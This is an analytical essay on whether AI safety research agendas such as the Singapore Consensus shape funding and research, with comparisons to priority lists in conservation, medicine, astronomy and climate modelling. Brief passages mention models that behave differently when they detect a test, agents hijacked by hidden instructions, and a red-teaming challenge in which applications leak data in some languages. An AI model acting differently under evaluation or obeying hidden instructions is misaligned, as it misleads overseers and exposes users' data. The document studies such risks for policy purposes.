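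This is a coordination problem. A published choice can settle it when each party does best by matching the others and gains more from matching than it spends on changing over. If a laboratory would have to spend 1.5 to rebuild its reporting system, and matching would gain it less than that, naming a format is not enough. If the laboratories disagreed about which format was better, they would argue before the choice, but once one had switched, the other would still do better to follow.

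A common format does not oblige anyone to report, though. A laboratory that discloses an embarrassing failure faces bad publicity and possibly lawsuits, while all its competitors learn from it. The decision to disclose is much more like the funders' problem. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents rely on news articles, and that data on incidents that never became public may be crucial. An agreed definition would make reports of those incidents comparable, but would give companies no new reason to write them.

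### Which priorities resemble which model

Most entries in the Singapore agenda are closer to the funders' problem, because somebody has to pay for experiments whose results others can use.

| Singapore priority | Closer to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Common terms and forms for incident reports | Coordination problem | Reports are more useful when all are alike |
| Ways for AI agents to identify themselves online | Coordination problem, once a design exists | An identifier is useful only if other systems recognise it |
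| Tests that models cannot recognise as tests | Public good | One team pays, and all evaluators can use the method |
| Unlearning that survives tampering | Public good | Any developer of open-weight models could adopt it |
| Agreed risk thresholds | Both | Using the same threshold costs little, but holding back a model that crosses it costs a lot |
| Worldwide screening of DNA orders | Both | Screening costs each supplier money and protects little if others do not screen |

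Blomquist and colleagues divide these problems into three kinds, some of which look easier than others. In the first, safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as in the model of the ten funders. In the second, it depends on the weakest participant. An attacker whom nine DNA suppliers turn away can go to the tenth, so careful suppliers need some assurance about the careless one. In the third, a single success is enough. If one laboratory finds a way to permanently remove a model's ability to design a pathogen, nobody has to find it again. One rich and determined funder could pay for that research even if all the others did nothing.

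The agenda is therefore likely to affect terms, formats and standards soonest. It can also save money by keeping two teams from unknowingly doing the same work, but it does not bring in new funding. Funders who are already willing to pay for expensive experiments can use it to decide which ones to support, but it does not oblige anyone to fund them.

### What funders and companies spend

There is no official total for spending on AI safety research, so estimates have to draw on grants and company accounts. The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest published on the forum LessWrong in July 2026, is a useful source on grants. For development spending, the research organisation Epoch AI has broken down what AI companies spent in 2025, while R&D World, a trade magazine, and Sacra, an investor-research site, give figures for Anthropic in 2026. The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts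 public. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, the *Financial Times* verified them.

| Spending | Amount | How the source arrived at it | What it omits or mixes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety grants through Longview Philanthropy, 2025 | Over $60 million | A staff member's statement | May overlap with other funders' totals |
| The same, first half of 2026 | $177 million | Rise in the running total on Longview's website, from $89 million to $266 million | Same overlap; the pace may not last |
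| Anthropic's model training, 2025 | $4.1 billion | Epoch AI took it from press reports near the end of the year | Omits staff; does not separate safety work |
| Anthropic's total expenses, 2025 | $9.7 billion | Epoch AI added a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion | Includes serving customers; a projection, not final accounts |
| OpenAI's total costs, 2025 | $34 billion | Audited accounts, as the press reported them | Includes serving customers |
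| Anthropic's research and development, first half of 2026 | $9.74 billion | R&D World's comparison with drug companies | Does not separate safety work |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure, January to September 2026 | $18.8 billion | Sacra's summary of quarterly results | Includes serving customers; omits most staff costs |

The largest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It gave about $1 billion in 2025, but AI safety is only one of its dozen or so causes, and the *ai safety funder bulletin* could count only its published grants. If Coefficient gave at least as much to AI safety as Longview did, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave its usual $30 million or more, AI safety grants in 2025 came to at least $150 million. If all of Coefficient's money had gone to AI safety, the total would have been around $1.2 billion, but the true figure is probably much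 closer to $150 million.

Even the top of that range is less than a third of what Anthropic spent on training models that year. The range runs from about 0.3% to under 3% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined costs. Those costs overstate the gap because they include serving customers, but they also leave out spending by Google, Meta and every Chinese developer, which understates it. The grants pay for training courses, advocacy and offices as well as research.

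Grants are growing quickly. According to the bulletin's forecast, Coefficient will more than double its giving in 2026. Longview will give about $350 million this year if its second half matches its first. With those two and a few smaller funders, the 2026 total probably passes $500 million. Anthropic spent nearly twenty times that amount on research and development in six months.

The grant figures leave out governments and companies' own safety teams, and the companies' spending could be large. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate that safety work used 6% of its AI research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. If the same share had applied throughout the first half of the year, and to salaries as well as chips, Anthropic would have spent about $580 million on safety in those six months, more than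 all the grants from Longview and the smaller funders in the same period. But that figure rests on one week and on Anthropic's own view of what counts as safety work, which is hard to check from outside. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that it is easier to see how much computing power a company uses than to tell safety research from capability research.

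Much of this internal work may also never become public. A company that makes its own chatbot harder to misuse has improved safety, but other developers can learn from that work only if the company publishes its methods.

A small share for safety does not by itself prove that the world spends too little. Safety research may need less money than development, just as inspecting a bridge costs far less than building one. The case for more money depends on what extra research would achieve, and the specialists in Joe O'Brien's survey thought that $10 million could bring measurable progress in many areas. Developers can easily pay for such research, since ten grants of that size would have cost about 1% of Anthropic's research budget for the first half of 2026.

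### Why some pay anyway

Developers still have a reason to hold back on safety research, because it uses chips that could serve customers or train the next model. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a laboratory that starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 45% with customers and 5% in safety. The 5% is an assumption, equal to 9% of the laboratory's research computing, or one and a half times Anthropic's estimate for its week in July. In the model, the laboratory then moves computing power from customers to safety during 18 months of very rapid progress, mostly early in that period. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of normal use, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower.

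Those percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan's model also has a regulator make the choice, and it includes a deadline instead of a rival who might overtake. A company making that choice itself would lose sales, while everyone would benefit from the lower risk. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders think the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

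In the model of the ten funders nobody pays, but in reality some funders do. Charitable donors are the easiest to explain. A donor who cares about all ten participants equally counts a return of 3 for each unit spent, not 0.3, and so has no reason to wait for the others. But there are few such donors. According to the bulletin, it is striking that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence has not yet brought in much money from new ones.

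Companies can have selfish reasons to fund safety research. In the model, a funder needs only another 0.7 in private benefit to break even, and customers' trust could provide it. The Singapore group describes doubts about the reliability and security of AI agents as a leading obstacle to their use, so a developer that removes those doubts can sell more agents. A reputation for care may also help a company recruit researchers or win over a regulator.

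Fear of accidents also gives developers a reason to pay for safety research. A developer whose model causes a disaster is the first to face lawsuits and lose customers, and the disaster may lead to new restrictions on the whole industry. The Singapore Conference on AI made a similar argument to companies in 2025, presenting trust as a way to leave the most room for innovation and avoid a backlash. The largest developers have the most to lose, so they are the most likely members of a privileged group.

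These motives favour some kinds of research over others. A company that sells agents has good reason to stop strangers from hijacking them with hidden instructions, because its customers would notice. It has much less reason to study how to make a competitor's open-weight model safe, or to repeat another laboratory's experiment. *Safeguarding the Safeguards*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advises governments and others acting in the public interest to target their support at alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse, since alignment also has commercial value. A government that followed this advice with $10 million to spend would leave research on preventing hijacking largely to the companies that sell agents, and might pay an independent team to test data filtering on a larger model.

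## What AI safety agendas have changed so far

An agenda with no budget or authority could still influence research if researchers adopt its vocabulary, funders use it to choose projects, or government institutes treat it as a work list. The meetings where experts write it might also bring rivals into contact, and critics might cite it to show what a company or government has neglected. The Singapore Consensus is about a year and a half old, and so far the evidence is strongest for contact between rivals. There is very little evidence that it has changed what anyone funds.

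Research that matches an agenda may have started for other reasons, so a match alone doesn't show that the agenda had any influence. A grant call that named the Consensus as the basis for its choices would be good evidence of influence. A programme that started before the first edition came out in May 2025 must have had another cause. Later programmes on the same subjects are harder to judge, because the first edition drew partly on the existing plans of companies and institutes. When one of them funds research that the Consensus lists, it may only be carrying out its own plan.

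### The offers of funding

Singapore wants the agenda to attract funding. IMDA cites the need for faster investment in safety research as a reason for holding the exchange, and Bengio and colleagues write that the 2026 meeting was meant to "drive investment" by public and private funders.

On 18 May 2026 Teo told the participants about "offers of funding" for research projects on the list, which she hoped would "move us from dialogue to action". She named no donors, sums or projects, and none appear to have become public as of early December 2026. Research grants often take more than six months to arrange, so the offers may still lead to grants. People outside the negotiations cannot yet tell whether the offers were firm pledges or expressions of interest.

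Singapore itself is unlikely to pay for much of the list. In the same speech, Teo said that the country "will not, and cannot" try to outspend the world's biggest spenders on AI. Two days later, the government updated its national AI strategy. The *NAIS update* (2026) commits over S$1 billion to public AI research and training between 2025 and 2030. Responsible AI is one of several priorities for the new research centres that this money will support, alongside others such as energy-efficient AI and robotics. The update promises investment in safety research through these centres but gives no figure.

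The update discusses the Consensus in its chapter on Singapore's international role but not in its chapter on research, which suggests that the government values it mainly as diplomacy. The government also writes that the Consensus has been "cited internationally" as a practical contribution, but gives no example.

Another Singaporean programme fits the agenda only loosely, since the agenda is technical and much of the programme's work would fall outside it. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance* (2025), a grant call from the national AI research programme, invited AI specialists to work with social scientists and humanities scholars on problems that AI causes for the economy and institutions.

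There is also little sign of research papers that give the Consensus as the reason for choosing their subject. This is weak evidence, because scientists rarely record why they chose a problem, and a project prompted by the first edition might only now be reaching publication. Even a citation would usually show only that the researchers had read the document.

### Agendas that came with money

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, linked a research agenda to grants ten years before the first Singapore meeting. In January 2015 it published a list of research priorities by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, with an open letter that thousands of people signed. Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research. That July, FLI announced about $7 million in grants to 37 projects, chosen from nearly 300 applications.

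The list clearly affected which projects got the money, because the same organisation published the priorities and ran the competition. It is less clear that the list raised the money, since Musk had been warning about AI in public since 2014 and might have given it anyway. The average grant was just under $200,000, enough to employ a junior researcher for a few years. The grants let university researchers work on a subject that had very few other funders, but put no conditions on the companies developing AI.

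The British institute's Alignment Project is a larger and more recent case. It funds alignment research and has its own list of research areas. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares the initial £15 million with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. The article also cites the £59 million that ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, had committed to a single programme, Safeguarded AI.

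In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced that the fund had grown to over £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other partners include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian and Australian safety institutes. The fund offers successful applicants between £50,000 and £1 million, as well as computing resources and expert advice, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*.

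The AI Security Institute says it received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals and announced 60 grants. About one application in 13 succeeded, with an average grant of roughly £450,000. At that average, funding all 800 would have cost £360 million. Many of the rejected proposals were no doubt weak, but the applicants already knew what they wanted to study and lacked money, which another list of priorities could not have given them.

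The Singapore Consensus is unlikely to have led to the fund. The British institute launched the Alignment Project at the end of July 2025, less than three months after the Consensus appeared, and would have needed some of that time to recruit partners and agree on terms. The institute's staff had also contributed to the Consensus, and its plans were among the sources for the first draft, so the institute probably influenced the Consensus more than the Consensus influenced the fund.

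With the money, the Alignment Project could hire people, buy computing time, and pay researchers from outside AI, such as cognitive scientists, to work on the problem. It has had less success in spreading the work around the world. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reports that the 60 projects are in eight countries, although applications came from 42. The grants are too recent for anyone to judge the research, and no developer has to use the results. OpenAI provides about a fifth of the money, so some researchers may study the weaknesses of a sponsor's models.

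Capacity reported in February that the organisers expected a second round of grants later in the year. By August the AI Security Institute was saying that the full £27 million had been awarded in the first round. The institute would therefore have to persuade its partners to pay again for a second round.

Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropic funder and one of those partners, also has its own agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026). The agenda has three aims: to explain and predict why AI systems pursue unintended goals, to develop measurements and remedies that still work in new conditions, and to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors or that interact with each other. Each aim leads to a set of research questions. One is how to build an evaluation that remains valid when someone deliberately optimises a system to pass it.

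Applicants have good reason to read these questions closely because they determine which projects are eligible for grants, an incentive the Singapore group cannot offer its readers. Schmidt Sciences offered grants of up to $1 million, and others of $1 million to $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years. It also accepts proposals that don't exactly match any of the questions if they serve the same scientific objective.

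Several of Schmidt's topics are also on the Singapore list, including models that behave differently when they detect a test. Schmidt could equally have taken this topic from the 2025 Consensus, from the research papers both agendas draw on, or from the experts it consulted in universities, companies and non-profits. The 2026 edition came too late to have any influence, since proposals were due on 17 May, the day before the main conference in Singapore.

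Schmidt Sciences is also a partner in a $10 million funding call on the safety of AI agents that belong to different owners and interact online. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* says the organisers expect market forces to solve some of the problems and want to fund research on those that companies would neglect. The 2026 Consensus covers much the same subject. But applications closed on 9 August, only weeks after the Consensus was published, so the organisers had probably settled the call's scope beforehand.

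In at least one case, funders were well ahead of the agenda. Leading AI developers and philanthropies set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects chosen from more than 100 proposals. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm, and a University of Illinois team is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that operate computers. Biological and cyber misuse are now among the most urgent subjects in the Singapore agenda. The Frontier Model Forum now has a seat on the steering committee and helped support the 2026 meeting, which gives it a direct way to bring its members' priorities into the Consensus.

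### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes can act on a shared list without a new fund, because they already employ people to test AI. The table shows the main joint exercises Singapore's institute has taken part in. "Network" refers to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

| Exercise | What the testers examined | Main result |
|---|---|---|
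| Network, November 2024 | One model's general knowledge, invented answers and performance across languages | Small differences in method could change the results |
| Network, first half of 2025 | The safeguards of two models in ten languages | Safeguards were often slightly weaker outside English |
| Network, July 2025 | AI agents, for data leaks, fraud and hacking | Lessons about how to test agents, more than a verdict on particular models |
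| South Korea and Singapore | AI agents on 12 routine tasks, for data leaks | Agents could complete a task and still mishandle data |
| Red-teaming challenge, 2026 | Generative AI applications in English and regional languages, for data leaks | Security was inconsistent, and protection across languages was inadequate |

The South Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested whether AI agents could do ordinary work without revealing sensitive information. They gave agents tasks with several steps, in settings such as customer service and office work, and examined both whether the agents finished the job and how they handled data. Singapore's institute concludes that completing a task correctly is not enough to show that an agent is safe. For instance, a test that checked only whether an agent issued the correct refund would record a success even if the agent's reply included another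 customer's address.

This finding is useful because many agent benchmarks measure only whether the agent completes the task. Twelve tasks are enough to show that such failures happen, but they give little evidence of how often a company would encounter them.

The 2026 red-teaming challenge had participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries. According to Singapore AISI's summary, the challenge was meant to find out how the risk of data leaks varies with language. For example, an application might refuse to reveal a customer's records when asked in English but release them when the same person asks in Malay. A developer who tested only in English would miss the problem. Local participants are particularly valuable because they know how people phrase such requests.

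Both exercises match entries in the Singapore agenda, but they also continue older work. The network had already tested agents for data leaks in July 2025, with Singapore leading that part. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA officials for the OECD about the first Consensus, describes a regional predecessor to the red-teaming challenge, with experts from countries including China, India, Indonesia and Japan. IMDA staff also helped to write the Consensus, so experience from the tests may have shaped the agenda.

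The network began its own tests six months before the first Consensus. Its members have been able to repeat exercises, translate prompts and compare methods because their governments pay the staff. Their results and their guidance for other evaluators still have an effect only if someone else acts on them.

Singapore has also signed two testing agreements with companies whose staff contributed to the 2026 Consensus. The first, with Microsoft, dates from 12 June. Lee (2026), in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*, links it to concern about Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find unknown software vulnerabilities by itself. Anthropic signed the second on 14 October and promised technical exchanges to evaluate its models, according to Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. It announced the agreement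 as it opened an office in Singapore, so it also had a commercial reason to be on good terms with the government. The May meeting may have made both agreements easier to negotiate, but both companies could see their value without a research agenda.

The Consensus has had no visible part in setting standards either. Singapore is helping to write an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on how to test generative AI, a subject that no global standard yet covers. The government plans to use lessons from its Global AI Assurance Sandbox in its work on standards, according to its strategy update. There, independent firms had tested 30 real applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. Such experience is probably a better basis for a testing standard than a list of unsolved problems, because a standard must describe procedures that testers can already carry out.

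### Vocabulary, contacts and criticism

IMDA's officials hoped the Consensus would provide "a common language for international collaboration", including among Southeast Asian countries. Some of that language is much older than the Consensus. FLI's 2015 priorities explained verification with the question "did I build the system right?" and validity with "did I build the right system?" Bengio and colleagues use the same two questions in their 2026 glossary. But software engineers had drawn this distinction for decades, and Russell and Tegmark worked on both documents, so the repetition is stronger evidence of continuity within a small group than of adoption by outsiders.

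Outsiders still use their own terms. Schmidt Sciences, for example, also uses "verification" to mean checking the answer to a problem, and asks which problems have answers that are easy to verify but hard to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the UN panel define loss of control differently, although both definitions were written after the first Consensus. A shared glossary is easy to adopt, but a funder or panel with its own purposes has no particular reason to change its wording.

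The meetings have had a clearer effect on who talks to whom, since the second one brought staff from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei into the process alongside their American competitors. But many of the scientists already knew each other from the International Dialogues on AI Safety.

Some of these contacts have also led to joint research, or at least made it easier. Several people from the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), a local research organisation, were among the 2026 contributors. SASH also worked with IMDA and the UN Development Programme to connect the May meeting with the UN's discussions in Geneva. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open* advertised a residential programme from 21 September to 4 December 2026. Fellows would receive S$5,000 a month and up to US$30,000 of computing for each project. Their mentors would come from institutions including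 Oxford, Tsinghua and Fudan universities, and from Concordia AI, whose staff helped write the Consensus.

The fellowship is small, and SASH might have created it without the Consensus. Still, it requires Chinese and Western researchers to supervise projects, which goes further than agreeing on a text. US$30,000 of computing can pay for experiments on existing models, but not for training a large one from scratch.

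Hosting two meetings probably also gave Singapore more standing when it proposed a UN convention on AI safety in September 2026. According to Garekar, however, the proposal came amid loud calls for AI safety from technology leaders, researchers and lawmakers. Those calls would have given Singapore a reason to act even without the meetings.

Critics have made little visible use of the Consensus, even though some of it would help them. For example, the Consensus describes the science of child safety as already fairly mature. If a company released an image model without the usual filters, a critic could cite this judgement and point out that experts from competing companies helped write it.

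The company could reply that it never agreed to do anything. Tucker and colleagues could criticise the UN's scientific panel by comparing its report with its mandate from the General Assembly. The Consensus gives companies no comparable mandate and sets no targets, so even a sympathetic reader would struggle to say how far behind a company was. A public record of which developers had published work on each priority would give critics more definite evidence, and the Singapore group could compile one for its next edition without anyone's permission.

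## What happened to research agendas in other fields

The first edition of the Singapore Consensus came out in May 2025, so it is too early to know what it will achieve in ten years. Conservationists, doctors and astronomers have published lists of research priorities for much longer, and some have counted how much of the listed work went ahead. The shares range from about a sixth to about two-thirds. They are hard to compare because the projects differ so much in difficulty, with a study of eczema being much easier to fund than a space telescope is to launch.

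### One hundred questions about biodiversity

In 2008 conservation scientists and practitioners met to choose the questions whose answers would do most to protect the world's plants and animals. They came from universities and international conservation organisations, mostly in Western Europe and North America, and settled the list through discussions and votes. Sutherland, Adams and colleagues (2009), in *One hundred questions of importance to the conservation of global biological diversity*, sorted the questions into 12 themes, such as climate change and freshwater ecosystems. They hoped the list would help funders decide what to fund, but had no research fund of their own. Of the older agendas, this one most resembles the Singapore Consensus, since it is a long, unranked list produced at a meeting.

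*Ten-year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, by Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, examined how other researchers had used the list of 100 questions. By July 2016, 229 papers had cited the list. Only 70 cited it to justify research on a listed topic, fewer than one paper per question. Another 104 cited it to support a general statement that biodiversity matters, and 32 cited it while compiling their own priority lists.

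The team then compared each question's importance with the amount of work it had attracted. They asked 222 conservationists to each rate the importance of ten randomly chosen questions from 1 to 10, which gave each question about 22 ratings. They measured effort by counting review articles published since 2009, reasoning that scientists write reviews once there are enough studies to summarise. The correlation between importance and effort was 0.29, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so differences in importance accounted for only about 8% of the differences in effort.

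Jucker and colleagues identified 21 of the 100 questions as neglected, meaning that they scored above average for importance and below average for effort. Several were about rivers and lakes, and others were about how education and economic growth affect people's relationship with nature. If importance and effort had been unrelated, about 25 questions would have been neglected, so researchers did only slightly better than chance.

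Even the weak correlation may not mean that researchers worked on the topics that most needed it. Respondents gave higher ratings to topics they knew well, and people tend to know about topics that already have a large literature. Jucker and colleagues do not settle what caused the correlation. They also had no comparison group of questions that narrowly missed the list, so they could not tell whether listing a question led to more research on it.

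### Patients' priorities in medicine

The James Lind Alliance is a British non-profit initiative that helps patients, carers and clinicians choose research questions together. It works through groups called priority setting partnerships, each covering one condition or area of care. A partnership collects questions through a survey, removes those that research has already answered, and holds a second survey to cut the list to 20 or 30. Participants in a final workshop rank these and agree on a Top 10. In *Priorities for Health and Care Research*, Crocker, Ogden and Moore (2023) counted more than 130 partnerships that had published a Top 10.

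The partnerships raise money to set the priorities, but most of the research depends on outside funders. Some partnerships are led by a charity that also awards grants. Crocker and colleagues found a stark contrast between the subjects of the British priorities and those on which Britain spends its health research money. They took this as a sign that the partnerships were finding unmet needs. It also means that a researcher who takes up one of these priorities may be moving away from the best-funded areas.

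*Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, a student dissertation by Tatum, traced what happened to 525 of the priorities. Funded research was under way or complete on 17% of them, an average of fewer than two per Top 10. The figure rose to 45% when steps such as a funder's brief for a future study were also counted. Priorities near the top of a list were more likely to have funding. So were questions that specified a group of patients, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome to measure, probably because they are fairly easy to turn into clinical trials.

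*What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?* (Staley, Crowe and colleagues, 2020) examines why some lists did better than others, using interviews with 20 people who between them knew 25 partnerships. One interviewee had led partnerships on both eczema and cellulitis, a skin infection. A patients' society supported the eczema group, but cellulitis had no such organisation, and there were too few people to keep promoting its list after it came out. Many groups had spent all their money and energy on reaching a Top 10 and had planned little for afterwards.

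Having a willing funder did not always lead to research either. One funder invited proposals on a listed question without first speaking to the partnership, and worded the invitation so badly that nobody could write a suitable proposal. Other calls drew few applications, and some interviewees concluded that the field had too few researchers with the skills or interest. The partnership on Lyme disease, whose chronic form is medically contested, could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group. Seven years later, no British research had addressed its priorities.

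The most detailed count concerns children's cancer. *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance* (Bish, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) matched 452 grants from 30 funders, worth nearly £113 million in total, to the partnership's 23 priorities. About five-sixths of the money went to studies that at least partly addressed the first priority, finding more effective and kinder treatments. Five priorities received nothing, including the one the children themselves had put first, which was making hospital a better experience, for example through better food, toys and visiting arrangements.

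Before this count, representatives of 16 funding organisations had met to discuss the list. Most thought their funding largely matched what they ought to fund. Each may have been right about its own grants while assuming that others were funding the rest.

PERUKI, a network of children's emergency doctors in Britain and Ireland, reports a much better result. It chose its first priorities in 2015 by surveying its members, who also carry out its research. According to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*, studies across several hospitals have since addressed most of them. This is the network's own assessment, and it concedes that its members may have favoured their existing research plans. A group that lists work it already wants to do and has the means to do will complete more of its list than a group of patients that has to persuade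 others to do the research.

### Telescopes and the agencies that pay for them

About once a decade since the 1960s, American astronomers have told the federal government which telescopes and space missions they most want. These decadal surveys go to the agencies that can build the projects, chiefly NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which also help pay for the surveys. According to SpaceNews, sponsors of the survey for the 2020s included NASA, the NSF, the Department of Energy and the Air Force.

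Bahcall, who chaired the astronomy survey for the 1990s, described in an essay in *Prioritizing Science* how its committee turned hundreds of opinions into a ranking. The 15 members took advice from specialist panels with about 300 members, and held open sessions that drew nearly 1,000 astronomers at a single conference. They then held three straw ballots. On the night before the final decision, Bahcall wrote a ranked list, and the next day the members took turns suggesting changes until they all agreed.

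The committee endorsed only about one in ten of the projects it studied. It sorted them by size, estimated their costs, and ranked ground and space projects together. Most agency staff opposed the combined ranking because they feared that trouble at one agency would delay another's favourite project, but Bahcall knew of no case of this happening. Adaptive optics, which corrects atmospheric blurring, ranked first among the moderate-sized projects and was by far the cheapest of them. According to Bahcall, astronomers accepted the cuts because they expected that officials would otherwise make the choices, and make them less well.

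*An Overview of Seven Astronomical Decadal Surveys* (Pan and Trimble, 2023) compared what the surveys asked for with what astronomers got. Roughly a third of the requested projects were operating within 15 years, mostly with federal money. Another third came later, or relied mainly on state, private or foreign money. The remaining third never happened, and astronomers might no longer want some of those.

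The result is better than that of most medical partnerships, although the surveys have had decades longer. But the agencies that commissioned the surveys delivered only about a third of the recommendations on time and mostly with federal money. Even the top priorities could take decades. The 2001 survey's highest priority in space became the James Webb Space Telescope, which launched 20 years later with a smaller mirror than planned. Its highest priority on the ground, a giant segmented-mirror telescope, led to two American projects that remain unfinished. Construction of one, in Hawaii, stopped after objections to building on a mountain with religious and cultural importance to some local people. Congress recently told the NSF to take both to the final design phase, according to the National Academies' *Committee on Astronomy and Astrophysics Concluding Session* (2026).

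Other projects were deferred or dropped. The 2001 survey also recommended the Terrestrial Planet Finder, which NASA has deferred indefinitely, and an X-ray mission called EXIST, which was absent from the next survey. The highest priority in planetary scientists' own decadal survey was to bring rock samples back from Mars. Congress effectively cancelled that mission in January 2026, according to New Space Economy (2026).

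Many of these failures came from a lack of money, and the most ambitious projects can take money from the others. Thomas (2016), in *Decadal Survey Midterm Assessment Highlights Dilemmas of Game-Changing Astronomy*, reports that costly top priorities had produced outstanding discoveries but put pressure on medium-sized projects. If the top-ranked project costs several times its estimate, an agency that follows the ranking may never be able to fund the fifth.

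### Shared experiments in climate science

Since 1995 the World Climate Research Programme, an international body that coordinates research, has organised the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres around the world run the same experiments on their own computer models of the climate. The programme does not pay for this work. The centres use their own staff and computers, which their governments mostly fund already.

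Committees of climate scientists agree on which experiments to run with climate models. In the sixth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), each participating model had to complete four core experiments and a simulation of the climate since 1850. In one core experiment, modellers suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide in the simulated atmosphere, and in another they raised it by 1% a year. Specialist groups designed further experiments and sorted them into tiers, so a centre with little computing time knew which to run first. The centres then put their results in a public archive in a common format.

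Dozens of climate modelling centres took part in the shared experiments, and the IPCC assessed the results in its 2021 report. A centre that chose its own experiments would save little money and would find it harder to compare its model with the others. Agreeing on experiments is therefore close to a pure coordination problem, so a published protocol can succeed without a budget or penalties.

Models can still give different results under a common protocol. In the sixth round, their estimates of the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide ranged from 1.8°C to 5.6°C. Because every model was run with the same change in carbon dioxide, scientists could at least tell that the spread came from the models and not from different experiments. The IPCC also used other evidence, including past climates, and judged a range of 2.5°C to 4°C likely.

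### Whether the research would have happened anyway

Most of these counts show how much research matches a list, and some of that research would have happened without one. Interviews by Staley and colleagues suggest that this is common. Researchers tended to use a Top 10 to strengthen the case for a study they had already planned, and nobody reported changing a research plan to take up a priority or abandoning a subject because it was missing from a list. This evidence is thin, because only three of the interviewees were outside researchers who had worked with a list. Some interviewees said that a list had given them the confidence to keep applying for a grant, so a list may affect which planned studies get funded even if it rarely changes what researchers want to study.

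The wording of a list also affects how much research appears to follow it. In the children's cancer study, all 452 grants matched at least one priority, because a priority such as finding kinder treatments covers most of the field. *Assessing the extent to which current clinical research is consistent with patient priorities*, a study of kidney patients on or near dialysis, found that only 17% to 23% of research addressed the patients' Top 10, depending on whether one looked at published papers, registered trials or funded projects. The difference between the two studies' percentages is therefore not a reliable measure of how much more closely one field follows patients' priorities than the other.

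One way to reduce the problem is to compare research before and after a list appears. In *Iran's research prioritization*, Fakhri, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) did this for national health priorities that Iran's health ministry had drawn up with 40 medical universities. They sorted 5,049 registered clinical trials by subject and start date.

| Type of disease | Share of trials on listed priorities, 2004–2008 | Share of trials on listed priorities, 2009–2013 |
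|---|---|---|
| Communicable | 62.5% | 56.4% |
| Non-communicable | 32.6% | 32.8% |

The total number of trials in the registry rose about sixfold between the two periods, but the share on priority subjects did not increase. The later period included more than 1,400 trials on national priorities, which could have looked like success without the earlier period for comparison. The comparison is flawed because the registry opened only in 2008 and relies on late registrations for the earlier years. It contains just 64 trials on communicable diseases from those years, so few that chance could explain the apparent fall. The ministry also published the list of priorities in 2010, a year into the period it was meant to guide.

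Some listed subjects did make up a larger share of trials. Among trials on communicable diseases, the share on resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs rose from 3% to 13%, while the share on leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease also on the list, fell from 19% to 3%. The list could have caused the rise, but it cannot explain why the share on leishmaniasis fell so far.

Another approach is to compare priorities that only just made a Top 10 with those that only just missed it. If a place in the Top 10 attracts money, funding should drop noticeably after number ten. In the figures from Bish and colleagues, priorities 8 to 10 attracted about £4.0 million and priorities 11 to 13 about £5.7 million, so there is no sign of a drop. This is only a rough test, because six priorities are too few to prove much. The study also counted grants from January 2020, before the partnership had agreed its list,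 so some of the money cannot have been a response to it. Other partnerships also publish their shortlists, and researchers could repeat the test across dozens of them.

Astronomers also lack a good comparison for judging their surveys. Pan and Trimble point out that they cannot run a "placebo control" in which nobody built anything like the top-ranked facilities. Nor can anyone rerun a decade without its survey. The COBE satellite, which studied the radiation left over from the Big Bang, went ahead although no survey had quite made it a priority, so NASA could choose a productive mission without a survey's recommendation. Bahcall's committee gave its highest priority in ground-based astronomy to better support for researchers and existing equipment. Officials often cited this recommendation when arguing for more money, but Bahcall admits that nobody can know how bad the situation would have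 been without it.

The effect of coordination is much easier to identify in climate modelling. Dozens of research centres would not have independently chosen to raise carbon dioxide by exactly 1% a year in their models, so CMIP's shared protocol clearly made their results comparable. Many of the centres would have studied global warming without it, so CMIP was not responsible for all of the research.

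### What the more successful agendas had in common

| Agenda | Who controls the research money | Order of priority | Date for review | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 biodiversity questions | Outside funders | None | None | 21 questions important but neglected |
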